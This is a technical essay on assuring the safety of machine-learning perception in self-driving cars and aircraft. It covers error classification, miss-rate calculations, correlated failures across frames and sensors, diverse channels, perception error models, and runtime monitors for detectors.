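A better reply to the objection is that the engineers may not need to know what causes the errors. Even if a dinosaur costume causes one, the brake controller receives only a list of boxes, and that list can be wrong in only a few ways.

For any frame and any person the detector should report, the output either contains a box for that person or does not. If it does, the box is on time or late, its position is close enough or not, and its label is right or wrong. Any other box in the list either belongs to a real person or is invented. These alternatives cover every logical possibility, so even an error in the reported boxes that nobody predicted must fall into one of them. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* observes that every ML fault appears as an incorrect output, which also supports classifying errors by output rather than by cause. If the car can deal with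 "no pedestrian reported" whatever the reason, for example because it brakes for any solid object its radar detects in the lane, the analysis no longer needs a separate entry for each cause of a missed pedestrian.

This is how I'd expect most successful designs to work, but the reply has limits.

"No pedestrian reported" is also the correct output for an empty road, so the car cannot recognise the error from the output alone. It needs a second source of information, such as the radar, and the causes of the error matter again because one cause can affect both sources. Heavy rain may blind both sensors, and someone lying in the road may be both unfamiliar to the detector and a faint target for the radar. The engineers now have to list only what can make the detector and the radar fail together, which is a shorter list than everything that can make the detector fail, but they still cannot prove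 it complete.

The alternatives are also exhaustive only for a single frame. If each of seventeen frames can have either of two labels, there are 131,072 possible sequences, too many for the engineers to analyse the effect of each on the tracking software. The engineers also have to choose the right place to define the error. A position error, for example, has to be defined by position on the road, because when the camera's mount sags, the car misjudges the distance even though every box is in the right place in the image.

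If engineers don't know what caused an error, they lack the triggering condition they need to reproduce or prevent it. Covering an error by its effect helps them prepare for causes nobody has thought of, but they still need to investigate the causes that turn up.

### When every part works as specified

Another objection would apply even if the log contained every error the detector could make. Diemert and Weber, following Leveson, argue that the older methods assume hazards come from technical failures, such as a stuck valve or corrupted memory. In complex systems, hazards also come from parts that interact as their designers intended. Leveson, whom Diemert and Weber quote, attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behaviour". The criticism applies more to FMEA than to HAZOP, because HAZOP teams look for deviations from the design's intent,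 which can occur without a broken part.

The driver who touches the accelerator is a fictional case, but the Tempe crash involved real ones. Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its classification changed, and it suppressed emergency braking for one second. Both behaviors were part of the design, so a complete list of wrong labels would not have included them.

An analysis limited to malfunctions can lead engineers to exclude a component from further safety work. Abbaspour and colleagues consider a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. In their scenario, the car's perception software wrongly places it on a motorway when it is on a similar road nearby, so the feature becomes available. Under ISO 26262, they assigned no special safety requirement, reasoning that the driver is responsible for checking the road. Under ISO 21448, the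 same scenario required further assessment because it could cause severe injuries that the driver might not be able to prevent.

Safety also depends on how people interact with a component. Larwood and colleagues imagine an AI tool that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its recommendations are repeatedly hard to understand, controllers may start to ignore even the good ones, or accept recommendations without understanding them. A list of the tool's wrong recommendations would not include either response.

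Khlaaf makes this objection most strongly. She considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems, partly because they focus on parts and miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole. Her objection to treating software failures as random counts against FMEA's frequency scores, but not against its list of failure modes.

She is right about emergent failures, but she also explains how to address them. She writes that engineers are meant to use FMEA inside a broader framework that covers the system's behaviour, and she names STPA and safety cases as necessary additions. Used this way, the log provides material for the system-level analysis. When the engineers reach step 4 of STPA and ask why the brake command might not come, they can use the entries for the wheelchair user and the frozen camera as scenarios. Without these entries, the analysis would include the detector but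 little about how it fails.

The accelerator scenario cannot go in the log, because the detector's inputs and outputs are correct. It belongs in the hazard analysis for the whole car. The engineers could justify every claim in AMLAS about the detector's errors without discovering this scenario.

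## How often component errors become hazards

The erroneous behaviour log describes each error and the car's response to it. Engineers also need to know how often the rest of the car will fail to compensate for the error, leading to a collision. Missing a pedestrian in one frame rarely matters, because another frame arrives a twentieth of a second later. A long run of misses can matter, and so can a pedestrian whom the detector and the radar both miss. Engineers estimate how often these failures happen by combining the components' error rates, and the result depends mostly on whether the errors are independent.

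### From a safety target to a miss rate

Pai works through the calculation for an aircraft. A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead while the aircraft taxis, and an ML model looks for No Entry signs in the images. When it finds one, the system warns the pilots that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai's calculation covers only the warning.

The pilots also watch for the signs, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure. US aviation guidance allows minor failures about once in 1,000 flight hours. The ML component gets only part of this allowance because other parts of the warning system can fail too. Its share is 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai halves this, assuming that an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average, so the component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

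The aircraft's speed limits how long the component has to detect a sign. At 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the three seconds a pilot takes to react, and another 20 metres while braking. The component has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to find the sign. It processes twelve images in this time and confirms the sign if the model detects it in at least six, in any order, so it fails if the model misses the sign in seven or more.

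Let p be the probability that the model misses the sign in any one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of at least seven in twelve images is

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

Each term is the probability of exactly i misses. The factor pⁱ is the probability that the model misses i particular images, (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ is the probability that it detects the others, and the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose the i missed images, which is 792 when i = 7.

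A miss rate of 0.1 gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of what the target allows. On this calculation, a model that misses a tenth of all images is good enough for a component that may miss only 2 signs in 10,000. But the margin is smaller than that suggests, because raising the miss rate by about a quarter, to 0.124, quadruples the failure probability and brings it to the limit.

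The number of detections required is also a design choice. By the same formula, a component that needed five detections could tolerate a miss rate of about 0.17, while one that needed seven could tolerate only about 0.08. According to Pai, Dmitriev and colleagues used a different formula in an earlier study of this system and chose five detections and a miss rate of 0.19. By the binomial formula, that combination fails on about 4 signs in 10,000, twice the target.

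If a warning requires fewer detections, a few mistaken ones are enough to trigger a false warning. Pai assumes that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign, and acknowledges that leaving out false detections makes his requirements too optimistic.

Pai uses the safety target to derive the miss rate that the model must achieve. Dong and colleagues instead estimate a trained model's probability of misclassifying a random input. They base the estimate on how often each kind of input occurs in use and how easily small changes to an input alter the model's answer. Engineers need both numbers because setting a required miss rate doesn't show that any model achieves it.

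### How many test images

A test on a limited number of images gives only an estimate of the true miss rate. Pai uses a result called Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many images are enough. If ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured rate and the true one, and δ is the acceptable probability of a larger difference, the number of independent samples must be at least

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

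Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 1 in 1,000. The formula then gives 26,393 samples. If the model misses the sign in 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 0.112. At a miss rate of 0.112, the component would fail on about 1 sign in 10,000.

The number of samples is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε would require four times as many. Pai calls the figure pessimistic, because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of the errors, and he mentions a normal approximation as an alternative that needs fewer samples. For a miss rate near 0.1, that approximation needs about 6,800.

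The samples must be independent, so engineers might have to take one image from each of 26,393 approaches to a sign, preferably at many airports. Taking twelve images from each of 2,200 approaches would produce enough images, but those twelve would show the same sign in the same light, and if the model missed the sign in one image, it would probably miss it in the next.

### When the misses come together

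The same problem affects the binomial formula. Suppose, using invented numbers rather than Pai's, that grime covers 1% of signs and the model misses these in 90% of images. It misses the other 99% of signs in about 9.2% of images, so its average miss rate is still 0.1. A grimy sign almost always produces at least seven misses in twelve images. The component therefore fails on about 1 sign in 100, fifty times the target.

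This model would pass the test with 26,393 images, because its average miss rate is exactly what the requirement allows.

The average miss rate alone gives very little information about how often the component fails. A rate of 0.1 means an average of 1.2 misses per approach. With that average, the component fails on 17% of signs if the model misses seven images in 17% of approaches and none in the rest, but it never fails if the misses are spread so that no approach has more than six.

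Pai acknowledges that his example does not satisfy the binomial formula's independence condition, because the images come from one camera in time order and the model always gives the same output for the same image. He defends the formula by saying that he uses it only to *set* requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a model that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. He therefore considers requirements derived from random misses to be the minimum that the system needs, and says they meet the target "by construction".

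The defence works only if the engineers verify the right requirement. Pai's list includes a limit on the miss rate per image and a limit on the failure rate per taxi operation. The model that cannot read grimy signs meets the first limit but exceeds the second. It also lies between Pai's best and worst cases, so a model between those extremes can meet the requirement per image and still fail to meet the target.

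Engineers can test the target directly. About 15,000 independent approaches without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the component fails on fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. This test needs no assumption about how the images within an approach are related. However, it is demanding, because even a component that fails on only 5 signs in 100,000 would have only about an even chance of passing.

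A much smaller test can show that the independence assumption is wrong. If misses were independent and the miss rate were 0.1, about 1 approach in 20,000 would have seven or more misses. If engineers replay 1,000 recorded approaches and find ten with that many, they can discard the assumption and look for what those ten have in common.

Pai also limits the proportion of misses in a set of twelve images to 0.187, or about two misses. Even if misses were independent, about 11% of approaches would have three or more, so it makes more sense to use this threshold as a reason to investigate than as a strict limit.

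### Voting over frames

Correlated errors also limit the benefit of the majority vote in the 2021 AMLAS guidance, where the pedestrian detector is right on 80% of frames. Real errors are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully correlated across the frames in a vote.

Suppose one pedestrian in ten is hard to recognise, perhaps because of dark clothing, and the detector finds such people in only 20% of frames. It finds everyone else in about 87% of frames, which keeps the average at 80%. For any one pedestrian, the errors are independent from frame to frame. The vote is then right this often:

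| Frames in the vote | All errors independent | One pedestrian in ten is hard | All frames right or wrong together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% | 80% |
| 25 | 99.96% | 90% | 80% |

Engineers can make the vote as reliable as they like by adding frames if the errors are independent. When some pedestrians are hard to detect, however, its reliability never gets much above 90%, because adding frames makes the system more likely to miss those pedestrians. An engineer who had seen only the improvement from one frame to five might expect 25 frames to help much more than they do.

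Longer votes also take time. A vote over twenty-five frames takes 1.25 seconds, during which the fictional car travels 17 metres, but it has only 12 metres to spare before it must react. Spacing the frames further apart would make them less alike, but the car would also travel further before the vote ended.

A safety case that relies on voting should therefore report the share of pedestrians that the vote misses. The share of frames that the detector gets wrong is easier to measure, but it cannot support the safety claim without evidence of how the errors cluster.

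### Two channels that fail together

Engineers can also add a second *channel*, a separate route from a sensor to the brakes. In the fictional car, the camera and its detector form one channel, the radar forms another, and either can trigger the brakes.

Suppose each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If instead one in ten of each channel's misses has a cause that makes the other channel miss too, such as heavy rain, both miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

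A *common-cause failure* is a failure of two or more supposedly separate safeguards for one shared reason. A simple way to include such failures is the *beta-factor model*, in which β is the share of each channel's failures that have a shared cause. If each channel fails with probability p, then

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the independent term is less than a hundredth of that. Adding a third channel that fails in the same rain would barely help. Two copies of the same detector given the same image have a β of 1, because a fixed model makes the same errors on the same input.

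Different teams, sensors and training data should reduce β, but they do not make it zero. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, use earlier probability models of software to explain why. Some situations are harder than others. If one channel has failed, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so the other channel is more likely to fail too.

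The effect is easy to calculate when both channels find the same situations hard. Let θ be the probability that a channel misses a particular pedestrian, and suppose that for any given pedestrian the channels err independently. Averaged over all pedestrians,

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the result of simple multiplication. The variance adds to it unless every pedestrian is equally hard to detect. For example, suppose 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is so hard to see that each channel misses them half the time, and each channel misses 1 in 2,000 of the rest. Each channel still misses about 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in about 1 in 4,000 encounters. This can happen even if the channels share no parts or programmers.

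Using different kinds of sensor helps because the pedestrians who are hard to detect differ between them. Someone in dark clothing at night is difficult for a camera to detect but may be easy for a radar. If the hard cases for one channel are easy for the other, both may miss the same person less often than the product of their individual miss rates would suggest.

Experience with conventional software supports using diverse channels, but the benefit for a particular system is hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby report that successive experiments showed that separately developed channels cannot be assumed to fail independently, although other results suggest that the average benefit of diversity can be considerable. They also note that Airbus flight control systems had apparently suffered no critical failure where diverse software was in place.

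Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, accept that combinations of ML perception models are generally more reliable than single ones. But they see "no feasible way to validate failure independence" and no strong reason to believe in it. Some scenes are hard to interpret, and they doubt that such scenes become negligible as developers collect more of them. As an example, they cite an accident in which a pedestrian ended up under the wheels of a Cruise self-driving taxi, and ask whether any test set would have included such a scene.

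Training two detectors on separate data may not prevent them from making the same errors. If two teams independently film the same city in different months, their data sets will have no images in common, but both will contain very few wheelchair users. Both detectors may then be poor at detecting wheelchair users.

Engineers can still roughly measure how many misses two channels share. If the camera channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, 100,000 recorded encounters should contain about 100 of its misses. They can replay those 100 encounters through the radar channel. If the radar misses 10 of them too, the channels are clearly not independent.

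If the radar misses none of the 100, the engineers can say with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 3% of the people the camera misses. This supports a claim of about 3 joint misses in 100,000 encounters, thirty times weaker than 1 in a million. To support the stronger claim, they would need about 3,000 camera misses, which would take about three million encounters. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly say that engineers can detect signs of dependence, or gain modest confidence in independence, but cannot validate independence to the level needed to multiply failure probabilities.

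### What independence saves in testing

*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) shows why engineers find the assumption attractive. It describes the safety method behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. One faulty sensor therefore cannot cause needless braking or prevent necessary braking.

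In 1,000 test encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. A sensor that never failed in 1,000 tries may still fail in the next, so Werling and colleagues estimate each failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two. This gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss, and if the misses are independent, the probability of this is

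$$p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

Engineers who treated the car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate. Werling and colleagues conclude that the design and their assumptions together reduce the data needed by a factor of 100.

That saving depends on the lidar and the radar failing independently. Suppose that something makes both fail in 1 encounter in 10,000. The car would then fail about ten times as often as the calculation predicts. But 1,000 test encounters have only about a 10% chance of including such a case, so the engineers would probably get the same test results and calculate the same low failure rate.

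Werling and colleagues note that lidar and radar software can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background, which could be such a shared cause. They assume as a first approximation that the sensors' errors are independent, then model the dependencies they can find. If a shared cause is known, engineers can divide the test data by it and estimate each sensor's performance separately for, say, stationary and moving objects. Independence is a more reasonable assumption within each group, though unidentified causes remain.

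A shared cause can also impair parts of a car at the same time even if they are not duplicates of each other. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery, so late detections tend to occur when the car needs more room to stop. An analysis that treated detection and braking as independent would underestimate the risk.

To find these causes, engineers need to vary several conditions at once. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with computer-generated data about how far away a sensor detects a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. A team that changes one condition at a time over 100 runs finds no effect from the vehicle's angle, because it varies the angle only at low speed, where the angle has no effect. A team that tests every combination of four conditions needs only 96 runs and finds that the angle has a large effect at high speed. An engineer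 who tested dusk alone and rain alone could overlook a shared weakness in the same way.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is safe. Their work grew out of the assessment of the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station has two systems, either of which can shut down the reactor on its own. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody claimed that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of the situations that require a shutdown. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that its design contains no faults.

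Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Littlewood and Rushby define p_A as the probability that A fails when a random situation demands action. They define p_B differently, as the probability that B is *imperfect*, meaning that its design contains a fault that could ever make it fail dangerously. They show that

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \le p_A \times p_B$$

Both channels can fail only if A fails in this situation and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when its engineers finished designing it, so a hard situation that makes A fail does not make B any more likely to be imperfect. The result is an upper limit because it assumes the worst case, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

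Suppose A fails in 1 situation in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect. Both then fail in at most 1 situation in 100,000. Engineers could not get this bound by showing instead that B fails in 1 situation in 100, because B's failures might coincide with A's.

The bound assumes that engineers have defined dangerous failures correctly and that either channel can bring the system to a safe state without much extra machinery to coordinate the two, since that machinery could also fail. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware faults, which they consider better understood and easy to add. The bound covers failures to act but not unnecessary actions, which a second channel tends to make more frequent.

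It also treats p_A and p_B as known, although they are judgements and the same doubt may affect both. Suppose an assessor thinks there is an even chance that the hazard analysis behind both channels is poor. If it is good, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, but if it is poor, each is a hundred times higher. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives about 2.5 failures in 10,000 situations, but multiplying them within each case and then averaging gives 5. Littlewood and Rushby address this with a more cautious bound built from three estimated quantities.

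In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to cases where channel B is only "quasi-perfect". The claim about B is then less absolute, but engineers must still justify exceptional reliability.

An ML detector cannot serve as B. The evidence that Littlewood and Rushby suggest for perfection includes a formal specification of the critical properties and a mathematical proof that the software meets it. The detector has neither, because nobody can formally specify what a pedestrian looks like. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers arrive at an ML model's behaviour by experimenting on a limited set of examples, and that its inner workings are too opaque to be understood as well as a claim of perfection would require. Anyone who has seen the detector miss a pedestrian must set p_B to 1, which reduces the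 bound to p_A.

The detector could serve as channel A, but the fictional car still needs a channel B. Its radar channel may have very simple braking logic, but the channel is not perfect if the radar misses someone lying in the road. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can undo the benefit of diversity. They mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which the software that filtered sensor readings had a poor algorithm and no diverse backup.

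### Simulating the errors

No formula covers a car whose speed, tracking software and brakes all affect whether a missed pedestrian leads to a collision. Engineers can simulate the car instead, but a realistic simulation of every raindrop and reflection that reaches a camera is slow and hard to get right. A *perception error model* avoids this by imitating only the mistakes. In Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, its output is

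$$\mathrm{PEM}(W) = W + \varepsilon$$

where W is the true state of the world and ε is the error that the sensors and ML model introduce.

Engineers would record the fictional car's detector outputs on drives where they know everyone's true position, and fit a statistical model to the errors. In the simulator, they would take a pedestrian's true position, add a random error from the model, and pass the result to the car's real tracking and braking software. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often the car hits someone.

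The error model has to include the timing of the misses as well as their rate. Yan and colleagues use a Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends on whether the detector missed the pedestrian in the previous frame. Suppose the fictional detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames on average, but once it has lost her, it has only a 10% chance per frame of finding her again. A gap then lasts ten frames on average, and the detector misses her in all seventeen frames between 40 metres and 28 metres in nearly 2% of approaches (0.1 × 0.9¹⁶). If the misses were independent, this would practically never happen.

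Yan and colleagues add random noise to the measured positions. A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also includes a bias of limited size, which could represent a fault such as a sagging camera mount. Noise changes from frame to frame, so tracking software can average much of it away, but the software cannot remove a constant bias.

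Werling and colleagues model the distance at which each sensor first detects an obstacle, rather than only whether it does, because a late detection can still reduce the speed of a collision. Suppose the three sensors in one simulated approach detect a pedestrian at 35, 22 and 18 metres. A car that needs two of them to agree will react at 22 metres, when the second sensor detects her. Given the fictional car's speed, response time and brakes on a wet road, it would hit her at about 26 km/h. A model that counted detection at 22 metres as a miss would give a collision speed of 50 km/h.

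In one of Werling and colleagues' illustrative examples, speed, angle and position explain about half of the variation in the logarithm of detection distance. The simulation treats the rest as random noise, but some of it may have causes that affect several measurements. For example, camera software calculates an object's speed from its changing position, so errors in the two tend to occur together. The researchers model these links too, because otherwise the simulation would again treat the errors as independent.

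Errors that nobody recorded will be missing from the model. If the drives included no wheelchair users, the simulated detector will recognise wheelchair users as well as anyone else. A basic Markov chain treats all pedestrians alike, so it would not reproduce the one in ten who is hard to recognise unless the engineers gave that group its own probabilities. The car's actions can also change the errors. When it brakes, its nose dips and the camera points lower, so errors measured at a steady speed may not match those during an emergency stop.

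Simulation also cannot cover every driving scenario, so Yan and colleagues use their error model to derive mathematical conditions under which a car's tracking error, such as its deviation from the correct following distance, stays bounded on average despite missed detections and noise. These conditions cover far more cases than individual simulations can, but they rely on a simplified, linear model of the car's motion.

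The bound also applies to the average squared error, which is a poor guide to how often large errors occur. If the average squared error in the following distance is 1 square metre, the distance could still be wrong by 10 metres or more up to 1% of the time. A safety case would usually need a much lower limit, so engineers would still have to estimate the probability of large errors separately.

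## Detecting errors while the system runs

A failure rate describes many encounters together, but the fictional car has to notice that something has gone wrong in a single encounter, while it can still act. The monitoring premise of the AMLAS argument claims that it does. On the road, the car has no correct answer to compare with its own. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that true labels are often unavailable during operation, so monitors rely on proxies, such as a change in the distribution of the inputs. How well a monitor works depends on how closely its proxy tracks the errors that matter.

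### What monitors check

An *operating-domain check* compares current conditions with the written limits of the domain, such as a minimum light level. It often uses sensors other than the camera, and engineers can review its rules as they would any other software. It covers only conditions that some sensor measures, and it cannot catch errors that occur within the limits, such as the detector missing a man in a grey coat at noon.

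*Out-of-distribution detectors* compare each input with the training data. The simplest, like the range check that SCSC describes, look only for extreme values of properties such as brightness. Others measure how far an image is from the most similar training images, or use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the difference between the original and the rebuilt image serves as an alarm score.

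A *confidence monitor* rejects outputs with low scores. It cannot catch a person the detector missed entirely, because there is no output to score. Engineers can partly address this by running several detectors, or one detector several times with random parts of it switched off, and measuring how much the results differ. If four detectors find nobody and a fifth outputs a box, the disagreement is a warning that the four may have missed someone. Hodge and colleagues consider such methods too approximate for most safety-critical uses during operation.

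A *failure predictor* uses examples of the model being right and wrong. One version stores the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside them. Another is a separate network that developers train on images labelled by whether the model missed a person.

A *plausibility rule* checks outputs against facts about the world. For example, a pedestrian whom the car has tracked for two seconds cannot vanish from the middle of an empty road, so if her bounding box disappears, there has been an error, whatever the cause. This rule depends on an earlier correct detection, so it cannot reveal a pedestrian the detector has never found.

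*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by the threat they address: conditions outside the operating domain, inputs unlike the training data, or errors by the model. It places any monitor that uses the model's internal values or outputs in the last group, even if its developers called it an out-of-distribution detector. An unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from the model's error on an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

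### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues evaluate all three groups with the same measures. For each of n inputs, the model is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects its output. Then

$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{\text{wrong and rejected}}{n}, \qquad \text{residual hazard} = \frac{\text{wrong and accepted}}{n}, \qquad \text{availability cost} = \frac{\text{right and rejected}}{n}$$

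The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the model's error rate, because the monitor either rejects an error or lets it through.

Suppose 100 frames each show a pedestrian, and the detector misses her in ten. Eight of the frames are unlike the training data, and three of the ten misses occur in those eight. The monitors below are invented, and the figures for random rejection are averages:

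| Monitor | Misses rejected | Good frames rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Rejects exactly the eight strange frames | 3 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Predicts misses, imperfectly | 6 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Rejects ten frames at random | 1 | 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rejects every frame | 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

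The monitor that rejects the strange frames identifies them without error, yet it lets seven of the ten misses through because they occur in ordinary frames. A low residual hazard means little without knowing how often the detector remains available. In the last row, the monitor lets no errors through because it rejects every frame, so the car can never use its detector.

Zimmermann and colleagues found much the same pattern with a real detector, YOLOv8. They tested whether scores from three methods for recognising unfamiliar images could separate photographs in which YOLOv8 had missed someone from those in which it had found everyone. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a higher alarm score to a randomly chosen photograph with a miss than to a randomly chosen photograph without one. Guessing gives 50%, and the three methods reached 52.5% to 54.3%. A failure predictor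 they trained for this task reached 92.9%.

The comparison favours the predictor, because the photographs came from the same collection as the training data and few of them can have been unfamiliar. The best of the three methods reached 68.9% on cartoons, paintings, tattoos and pictures of bad weather, and the predictor reached 80.3%. Unfamiliarity is a better sign of error when the inputs are unfamiliar, but the predictor still did better on average.

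The predictor compares the detector's internal values with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and is trained to make the two differ more on images in which the detector misses someone. With a threshold that rejects 5% of the good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the predictor accepted, up from 64.3% without the predictor. In bad weather, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images.

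No additional people were detected in any of these tests. The percentage rises because the predictor removes bad images from the count, and the people in those images stay undetected until the car takes some other action. Some of the gain may also come from rejecting crowded images, since a single missed person makes an image bad.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested a monitor from each group on a small neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach. In service, satellite navigation and motion sensors could supply the position and attitude. The domain also required clear daylight, but the check could not cover this because the data set had no record of the weather.

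The out-of-distribution detector measured brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (how varied the pixels are). It rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training images. The failure predictor stored the ranges of the network's internal values for correct detections.

The test used 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or added a false one. The researchers required an IoU of 0.7, so some of these errors might be harmless in a landing. The last column below is the residual hazard divided by the share of images accepted:

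| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Failure predictor | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three in sequence | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors removed almost half of the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds complement each other. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082, so most of the monitors' gain of 0.097 came from rejecting so many images. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks, only slightly less often than on unchecked images.

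Only the failure predictor was much better than chance. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the operating-domain check and 21% for the out-of-distribution detector. This measure is somewhat unfair to the operating-domain check, which should reject images from outside a normal approach even if the network finds the runway. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

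They also damaged the test images in five ways, at three levels of severity. On the noisy images, the out-of-distribution detector achieved a residual hazard of zero, but only by rejecting almost every image, including the 68% that the network got right at the mildest level. This may be acceptable if such noise is rare.

"Frosted" blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, is more worrying. At medium severity it raised the network's error rate from 20% to 39%, but the detector rejected 19% of the images, the same share as for undamaged images. The blur presumably left most of the four measurements within their usual ranges. Even with the failure predictor added, the residual hazard was 0.275, higher than for undamaged images with no monitor.

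The failure predictor did worst on the noisiest images. The network was wrong on 82% of them, and the predictor rejected only about one error in seventeen. Dario and colleagues attribute its weakness on damaged images to its dependence on the network it monitors. Another likely reason is that it examines the internal values behind each box, so when noise stops the network from outputting a box, the predictor may have nothing to examine.

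### A rule that pedestrians do not vanish

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe FAME, a system for turning plausibility rules into monitoring software. Engineers write each rule in Signal Temporal Logic, a notation for how measured values may change over time. One of their examples is

$$G\big((\text{dist} < 30 \land \text{pedestrian}) \rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{conf} > 0.8)\big)$$

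G means "always" and F with the interval means "at some point in the next 0.1 seconds". So whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away, its confidence score must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A program generates the monitor from this rule.

Yang and Wang tested a slightly different rule on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Any object classified as a pedestrian in a 30-metre zone ahead of the car had to score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the frames it spent there. They ran 100 normal scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in the normal runs and used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues' predictor runs a second large network on every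 image.

In one run, the car turned toward the low sun and the detector failed to detect a nearby pedestrian for twelve consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because she had disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the zone. An out-of-distribution detector might also have flagged the glare, but it would not have indicated that a pedestrian was there.

Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same rule the monitor checks. The 93.5% figure therefore mostly measures how well the monitor applies the rule, and it does not show how many dangerous errors break the rule. In both of the failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as another object, such as a statue. The rule applies only to objects classified as pedestrians, so it did not cover these cases.

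Yang and Wang also propose the rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue. This is easy to check in a simulator, because the simulator records which objects are pedestrians. On a road, the monitor would need the correct classification, which the detector failed to provide. A more practical rule would flag an error when an object classified as a statue walks, though it would miss a pedestrian who is standing still.

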